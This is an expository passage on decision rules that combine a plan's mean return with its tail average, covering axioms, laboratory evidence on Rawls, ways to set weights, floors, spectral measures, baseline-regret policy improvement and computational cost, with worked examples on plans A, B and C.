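Ellsberg's rule reproduces both common choices. It also gives a reason for the weight on the mean, ρ, which is how much the chooser trusts the estimated model. The rule has the same form as the contamination identity, with ρ in place of w. But this justification covers only model uncertainty. When the probabilities are known, as with a fair coin flip, there is no doubt about the estimate, and the rule reduces to the mean.

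### Axioms for mixtures

Decision theorists often defend a rule by deriving it from simple requirements on preferences. John Milnor did this for Hurwicz's rule in 1954. One of his requirements is that listing the same circumstance twice should not change the ranking. The requirement is reasonable if the list is arbitrary, and it explains why Hurwicz's rule gives an option the same score whether a result occurs in one circumstance or in ninety-nine.

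Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the central theorem for unknown probabilities in 1989. They replace the independence requirement of expected utility with two weaker ones. Mixing each of two options with the same sure payoff must not change their ranking, and a mixture of two equally good options must be at least as good as either. The urn shows why someone might want the second requirement. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are equally good, and half of each pays $50 whenever the ball is not red, which has a known probability of two thirds. Under Ellsberg's rule with ρ = 0.5, this hedge scores 33.3 and each separate bet scores 16.7.

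Together with some standard conditions, these requirements imply that the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of distributions. Ellsberg's rule does this with a set that shrinks towards the best estimate as ρ rises. Mongin and Pivato use the same formula in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation* to extend Rawls's criterion for distributing resources.

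Menahem Yaari's dual theory of 1987 makes a similar argument for known probabilities. It applies independence only to payoffs that rise and fall together. If three plans all do better in the same circumstances, replacing half of each of the first two with half of the third must not change the ranking of those two, because the third offers no hedge against either. The resulting scores weight each return according to its rank among the possible returns, and the sum of a mean and a tail average is one such score.

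The axioms support families of rules, so they do not justify choosing a mean plus one tail average over a smoother set of weights, and they do not determine q or w. The argument also persuades only people who accept the weaker requirements and find full independence too strong.

### Does risk attitude belong in the utility function?

Many economists would object that utilities already account for aversion to risk, which makes the weighted sum unnecessary. If each return measures how much the person values the outcome, the mean return is the right score, and adding a term for the downside counts the same concern twice. Harsanyi makes a related point against Rawls, who thought such utilities reflected only attitudes to gambling. On Harsanyi's view, someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 may attach great importance to having $1,000 and little to losing $5.

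If the designer of plan A chose −200 to reflect the full seriousness of the bad outcome, the mixed criterion at q = 0.1 and w = 0.5 multiplies that seriousness by 5.5. If −200 is a sum of money, it doesn't yet account for the seriousness. The objection therefore applies only to reward functions that already do. Some mixed criteria are also consistent with expected utility.

| Score, when the probabilities are known | Consistent with expected utility? |
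|---|---|
| Exponential criterion | Yes, with an exponential utility function |
| Mean minus a charge for shortfall below a fixed target | Yes, with a utility function that bends at the target |
| Mean plus tail average | No, because the bend moves from plan to plan |
| Mean plus worst case | No, because a tiny probability can have a large effect |
| Mean minus variance | Not in general, though it is for normal returns |

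Subtracting variance from the mean can even make a free lottery ticket score worse than no ticket. A ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing, has a mean of 10 and a variance of 900. With a penalty of 0.02 per unit of variance, it scores −8, while having no ticket scores 0.

The conflict for the tail average is subtler. A project gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise. At q = 0.1 and w = 0.5 it scores −1, so the manager refuses it. Now suppose there is an even chance that a fire will stop the project and cost the firm 20, whatever the manager decides. The worst tenth of outcomes are then all fires. Accepting the project scores −13 and refusing it scores −15, so the manager accepts. If the manager then learns that there will be no fire, they want to refuse again. An expected-utility maximiser never changes their mind this way, because a fire leads to the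 same loss under both options.

The conflict disappears within a single decision problem. Calculating the tail average involves finding the best value of a target b. Once b is fixed, the mixed criterion is the mean of a utility function with slope w above b and w + (1 − w)/q below it. The plan that maximises the mixed criterion also maximises this expected utility when b is set to the best value for that plan, so an observer who saw only that one choice could not tell which of the two the chooser was using. Inconsistencies appear across several decisions or when information arrives partway through, and a planner can avoid those caused by new information by committing to a complete policy in advance.

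Some philosophers reject the demand for full independence. Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person may care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread as well as the value of each, and so may give the worse ones extra weight. On that view, the manager's reaction to the fire is an acceptable drawback. The dispute is still open, and it matters more for a planner who revises decisions every month than for one who chooses once.

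### What groups choose

Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey tested Rawls's prediction in the laboratory in 1987. Groups of five students learned about four principles for distributing income and then discussed which one to adopt. The principles were to maximise the lowest income, to maximise the average, to maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum, and to maximise the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. Members did not know which income class they would be in. After the group agreed on a principle, each member was randomly assigned to a class, and their payment depended on it.

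Frohlich and Oppenheimer's *Choosing Justice* (1992) gives results for 81 groups. About 78 per cent chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum, 12 per cent to maximise average income alone, and 9 per cent to maximise average income with a limit on the income gap. Only one group chose to maximise the lowest income. Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa repeated the experiment in Poland and reported in 1991 that maximising the average with a guaranteed minimum was again the most popular choice.

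Respondents favoured maximin in surveys that offered a different set of options. *The French and the Italians in relation to the difference principle* uses representative surveys from France in 2009 and Italy in 2016, with scenarios meant to place people behind a veil of ignorance. Maximin had considerably more support than strong equality or maximising total or average wealth. Those comparisons don't show how maximin would fare against an average with a guaranteed minimum, which clearly beat it in the laboratory.

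The laboratory results are good evidence that people who discuss the matter want to protect the worst-off without ignoring the average. They are weaker evidence about what is rational. Samuelson's lunch companion was a distinguished scholar, but his pair of answers may have been a mistake. The students stood to lose only a modest payment, so Rawls's third condition, an outcome that one could hardly accept, did not hold. Their choices reflected views about fairness as well as attitudes to risk, and a company deciding when to replace an engine does not need to consider fairness. The principle they preferred was a limit of the kind Hodges and Lehmann proposed, and a weighted sum was not among the options.

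## Choosing the weight, and other ways to combine the two aims

A manager who wants both protection against bad results and a good average has to turn those aims into a rule. The mixed criterion needs a mean weight w and a tail fraction q, which Lobo and colleagues call "domain specific" and leave to the user. Other rules need different settings, such as a minimum tail average or an existing policy to compare against.

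### Setting the weight

One method is to compute the best plan for many weights, plot each plan's mean against its tail average, and let the decision-maker pick a point on the curve. *Monotone 2D Integration Scheme for Mean-CVaR Optimization via Fourier-Trained Transition Kernels* (2026) does this for a pension portfolio at q = 0.05. It gives the mean a weight of 1 and the tail average a weight of γ, and varies γ from 0.01 to 1,000, so w falls from about 0.99 to 0.001.

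The decision-maker does not have to name a weight, but the curve shows only two numbers per plan, and the policy behind a point can be surprising. At γ = 10, a saver whose wealth is well below a certain level holds more shares to improve the worst outcomes. The saver holds fewer shares near that level and more again well above it. Someone who does not want a struggling saver to take extra risk should know this before choosing the point.

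Another method is to ask someone which trade-offs they would accept and calculate the weight from their answer. If they would give up 1 unit of mean only for an improvement of at least k units in the tail average, then w = k/(1 + k). For example, k = 3 gives w = 0.75.

Asking the manager what certain amount would be as good as each plan can help check the answer. Suppose the manager finds plan B exactly as good as a certain 26. At q = 0.1, B scores 72w − 10, so w = 0.5. Plan A, which scores 270w − 200, should then seem as bad as a certain loss of 65. If the manager would need a payment of only 20 to accept A, then 270w − 200 = −20 and w = 0.67 instead.

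Changing q cannot reconcile these answers. When a plan has two possible returns and the bad one has a probability of at most q, the settings affect the score only through

m = w + (1 − w)/q

which is the number of times its probability that the bad outcome counts. Plan A scores 100 − 30m and plan B scores 70 − 8m. The manager's answer about B implies m = 5.5 and the answer about A implies m = 4. Either one answer is a mistake or the manager does not rank plans by a mixed criterion of this kind.

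A manager can avoid choosing a weight by setting a budget for lost mean, which is the most average return they are willing to give up. The planner then finds the best tail average within that budget. With a budget of 10, plan B qualifies and plan C does not. The manager knows the largest possible loss of mean in advance, but the rule will give up 9 units of mean to improve the tail average by 1 if nothing better is available. Gotoh and colleagues describe a related method, in which the user sets a target and the planner finds the most robust plan whose worst-case expected reward exceeds it.

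They also examined how to set robustness from data. Many researchers fix a confidence level of 90, 95 or 99 per cent, which ignores both the data and the objective. In a portfolio problem with 10 assets and 50 months of data, those levels gave very conservative plans. Picking the setting with the best average on resampled data instead selected no robustness, although a moderate amount would have cut the variance by 42 per cent while lowering expected utility by 0.07 per cent.

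In a second problem, which used a breast cancer dataset, the setting with the best average improved the average by 1.1 per cent and cut the variance by about 33 per cent. Doubling that setting lost the small gain in the average but cut the variance by almost 40 per cent. Gotoh and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the mean and variance on resampled data and choosing a setting from the curve. For a mixed criterion, the tail average can replace the variance.

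### How the settings can mislead

The mean and the tail average are in the same units, so measuring returns in pence instead of pounds does not change the ranking. Other downside measures lack this advantage. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) lets a saver choose a disaster level of wealth instead of a tail fraction. The downside measure is then the share of worst outcomes whose average equals that level. With a disaster level of −50, the share is 0.2 for plan A and zero for plans B and C, because no part of B's or C's tail averages as little as −50.

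Suppose a saver scores plans by the mean minus 100 times this share. With returns in pounds, A scores 70 − 20 = 50 and B scores 62, so B ranks higher. With returns in pence, A scores 7,000 − 20 = 6,980 and B scores 6,200, so A ranks higher. A weight that combines money with a probability therefore has meaning only if the currency unit is stated.

The effect of a given mean weight also depends on q. At w = 0.1, the mixed criterion ranks C first when q is 0.10 and B first when q is 0.11. In sequential problems, changing q can change the optimal policy. In an example by Godbout and Durand, the optimal action in the same state is different for each of the tail fractions 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

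A very small q leaves too few observations for a reliable estimate. But if q is much larger than the probability of the disaster the manager is worried about, ordinary outcomes dilute the tail, as the returns of 100 do in plan A when q = 0.2.

Tuning w on the same data used to judge the plan creates another optimiser's curse. Suppose ten weights lead to equally good plans, and the test score of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3. The best of the ten scores will be about 4.6 too high on average. In practice the overestimate is smaller, because all ten plans face the same test cases and their errors are partly correlated. Even so, a method that gets ten attempts has an unfair advantage over a rival that gets one. Choosing w on one set of data and reporting results on another solves this problem.

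### The rivals on plans A, B and C

The table shows when each rule selects each plan. The tail average uses q = 0.1 except in the row where q varies.

| Rule | Selects C | Selects B | Selects A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w below 0.14 | w from 0.14 to 0.96 | w above 0.96 |
| Best mean above a floor on the tail average | Floor above −10, up to 0 | Floor above −200, up to −10 | Floor of −200 or lower |
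| Best tail average within a budget for lost mean | Budget of 70 or more | Budget from 8 to just under 70 | Budget below 8 |
| Best tail average first, then best mean | Always | Never | Never |
| Tail average alone | q below 0.114 | q from 0.114 to 0.733 | q above 0.733 |

Optimising the downside first does not help here because it selects plan C, the only plan with a tail average as high as 0. Rigter and colleagues, who tested this rule, object to floors because a user may not know which ones are achievable. With these three plans, no floor above 0 is achievable. Even raising the floor by only 0.1, from −10 to −9.9, rules out plan B and lowers the mean by 62 units.

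### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

A floor can select plans that no weight can, as plan E showed. With a tail average, this can happen even when randomising is allowed. In an example by Křetínský and Meggendorfer, a safe plan always returns 5, and a risky plan returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. A randomised plan that uses the safe plan with probability 0.75 and the risky one with probability 0.25 returns 0 in 2.5 per cent of runs. At q = 0.05, its tail is half zeros and half fives.

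| Plan | Mean | Tail average, q = 0.05 | Mixed, w = 0.4 | Mixed, w = 0.5 | Mixed, w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Risky | 9 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Randomised | 6 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.25 | 4.6 |

Someone who needs a mean of at least 6 and a tail average of at least 2 can use only the randomised plan. Maximising the mean while keeping the tail average at or above 2.5 also selects it. A weighted sum never selects it, because the safe plan beats it at any w below 0.71 and the risky plan beats it at any w above 0.45.

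On a graph, the randomised plan lies below the straight line between the other two. A plan on that line with a mean of 6 would have a tail average of 3.75. The frontier is therefore not concave. Randomising cannot raise it to the line because the tail average is calculated using the best target b for each plan, and a random mixture must use a single b even when the plans in it have different best targets.

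With two ordinary expected rewards, randomising does fill such gaps, as *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) confirms. But if policies must be deterministic, weighted sums may still miss undominated ones. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested this on learning programs with several rewards and found that, even with 11 weightings, the weighted sum had trouble finding solutions in the non-concave parts of the frontier.

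A rule called Chebyshev scalarisation did better, although it also missed some solutions. It measures how far each plan falls short of the best achievable value of each aim, then picks the plan whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In the example, the best values are a mean of 9 and a tail average of 5. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 4 for the safe plan, 5 for the risky plan and 3 for the randomised plan, so the rule picks the randomised plan.

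The gap also disappears if the planner takes the tail average over models instead of outcomes. Suppose the risky plan has an expected return of 0 in a tenth of the plausible models and 10 in the rest. The randomised plan then has an expected return of 3.75 in the bad models, which puts it on the line. At w = 5/9 all three plans tie, so the planner still needs a floor or some other rule to choose the randomised one.

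The missed plans are a drawback only for people who have a firm minimum, or whose rate for trading the mean against the tail average changes as the tail average gets worse. Someone with a constant rate has no reason to want the randomised plan because, whatever that rate is, either the safe or the risky plan is better.

Planning programs often enforce a floor by giving it a penalty weight and raising that weight until the plan complies. This turns the floor back into a weighted sum, and on a frontier like the one above the program can jump between the safe and risky plans without settling on the randomised one. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes the plans that some weighted sum can select from the usually larger set of plans that no other plan dominates. A planner who draws a frontier by varying w offers the decision-maker only the plans that a weighted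 sum can select.

### Softer tails

The tail average alone also selects plan B for a wide range of q. At q = 0.18, it gives plans A, B and C the same scores as the mixed criterion at q = 0.1 and w = 0.5, because m is 5.5 in both cases.

The two criteria differ when bad results are more common. Suppose a plan returns 10 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. The pure tail average at q = 0.18 ignores the best 82 per cent of outcomes, so it equals −1, and the planner rejects the plan and does nothing. The mixed criterion scores the plan at 0.5 × 6.7 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.85, so the planner accepts it.

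Both criteria are spectral risk measures, which give each percentile u of the return a weight φ(u):

score = ∫ φ(u) · (return at percentile u) du, for u from 0 to 1

The weights φ must average 1 and must not increase as outcomes improve. For the tail average, φ is 1/q up to q and zero above it. For the mixed criterion, φ is w + (1 − w)/q up to q and w above it, so its weights drop sharply at q.

Moghimi and Ku list several smoother alternatives. One is the dual power measure, φ(u) = α(1 − u)^(α − 1). For a whole number α, it equals the expected value of the worst of α independent runs, which is easy to explain to someone who doesn't know what a tail average is. With α = 2, plan A scores 43, plan B scores 54.8 and plan C scores 0. B stays first until α reaches almost 20. The user still has to use judgement to choose α, but sets only one number instead of two.

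### Improving on a policy already in use

Many organisations already have a policy that works reasonably well, and the manager's main fear is replacing it with a worse one. Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, call a new policy safe if it performs at least as well as the existing one (the baseline) under the true model. They assume the planner has an estimated model and a limit on its error for each state and action, and they compare four ways to find a safe policy.

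The cheapest subtracts a penalty from each reward in proportion to the possible error, then solves an ordinary MDP. The penalty is

γ · R_max · e / (1 − γ)

where R_max is the largest possible reward and e is the error limit, the sum of the possible errors in the transition probabilities. At γ = 0.95 and e = 0.1, the penalty is 1.9 times the largest possible reward, so this method often finds no acceptable policy and keeps the baseline.

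Solving a robust MDP is less cautious but slower. The planner adopts the new policy only if its worst-case return exceeds the baseline's known return. A third method maximises the return under the estimated model while requiring the worst-case return to be at least the baseline's return. Adding this floor to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ produces a weighted sum of estimated and worst-case return, with weight w = 1/(1 + λ) on the estimated return. The floor determines the weight, so nobody has to choose it. But the resulting policy has to follow a simulated copy of the system alongside the real one, which makes it awkward to use.

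Their final method compares the two policies under the same model and maximises the smallest improvement:

max over π of min over P in U of [ρ(π, P) − ρ(baseline, P)]

The baseline scores 0, so the chosen policy cannot be worse than the baseline if U contains the true model. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example in which a new policy returns 11 under one model and −9 under another, while the baseline returns 10 and −10. The new policy is better by 1 under both models, but a test that compares its worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, 10, rejects it.

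The method can also improve part of a policy. If a business has one division with a good model and another with a poor one, the planner can optimise the first and leave the second unchanged. The ordinary robust test may reject the whole change because of the poorly modelled division.

Petrik and colleagues tested an approximate version of the regret method on a simulated website and on a battery that buys and sells electricity. On the website problem, planning from the estimated model alone could do much worse than the baseline when data were scarce. The regret method was reliably safe and improved significantly on the baseline even then. On the battery problem, it gave the best results in most cases, although each result was an average of only five runs.

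Baseline regret does not always correct an overcautious baseline. Suppose plans A and B do badly in the same tenth of the plausible models. If C is in use, switching to B could lose 10, so the rule keeps C. If B is in use, switching to A could lose 190 and switching to C could lose 70, so the rule keeps B. If A is in use, the rule keeps A, because B would earn 30 less in the good models. So the rule keeps whichever plan the manager started with. To recover the average return lost by using C, the manager would have to risk doing worse than the baseline, for example by applying the mixed criterion to the improvement over the baseline, as Brown and colleagues do.

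### The cost of computing a plan

When only the rewards are uncertain, the linear program by Brown and colleagues finds the best mixed policy efficiently for every w. They note that other convex risk measures, including the exponential criterion, also work, although the problem is then convex rather than linear.

Uncertain transition probabilities make the problem NP-hard, whether or not the policy may randomise. The best policy may also need to randomise and, as in Xu and Mannor's junction example, to remember earlier events. Minimising baseline regret is NP-hard too, except when the planner knows the baseline's transition probabilities exactly. The baseline's return is then the same under every model, and the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP. Petrik and colleagues' approximate method always treats these probabilities as known exactly, which is reasonable when the data come from running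 the baseline.

For a known model with outcome risk, the answer depends on what counts as the return. Křetínský and Meggendorfer study two kinds of return, the value of the first target state a run reaches and the long-run average reward per step. In both cases, a planner with a single reward can check in polynomial time whether some policy meets floors on the mean, the percentile and the tail average. The percentile can take only a limited number of values, so the planner solves a linear program for each one. With several rewards, each with its own floor on the tail average, the problem is NP-hard.

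The policies that meet such floors can be awkward to use. With long-run averages, a policy may have to choose at random once, at the start, and then keep to that choice. If it chose again at every step, almost every run would eventually end up with the risky option. A policy that is not allowed to randomise can need an exponentially large memory, even in a problem with three states.

### Matching the rule to the problem

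A floor suits a minimum imposed from outside, such as a lender's condition or a legal requirement, because the planner has no authority to trade it away. A weighted sum suits repeated decisions in which the planner can say how much an improvement in the tail average is worth, and it is most convenient when only the rewards are uncertain. Optimising the downside first makes sense when no gain in the average could justify a worse tail. A smooth spectral measure avoids an arbitrary cutoff when no particular percentile separates bad outcomes from ordinary ones. Baseline regret suits an organisation with a proven policy and uneven data.

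Before choosing among these rules, a planner can check how much the choice matters by computing the plan with the best mean and the plan with the best tail average, breaking ties by the other measure. Every undominated plan falls between these two on both measures, so if they are close on both, the choice of rule hardly matters. For plans A and C, the gaps are 70 in the mean and 200 in the tail average.
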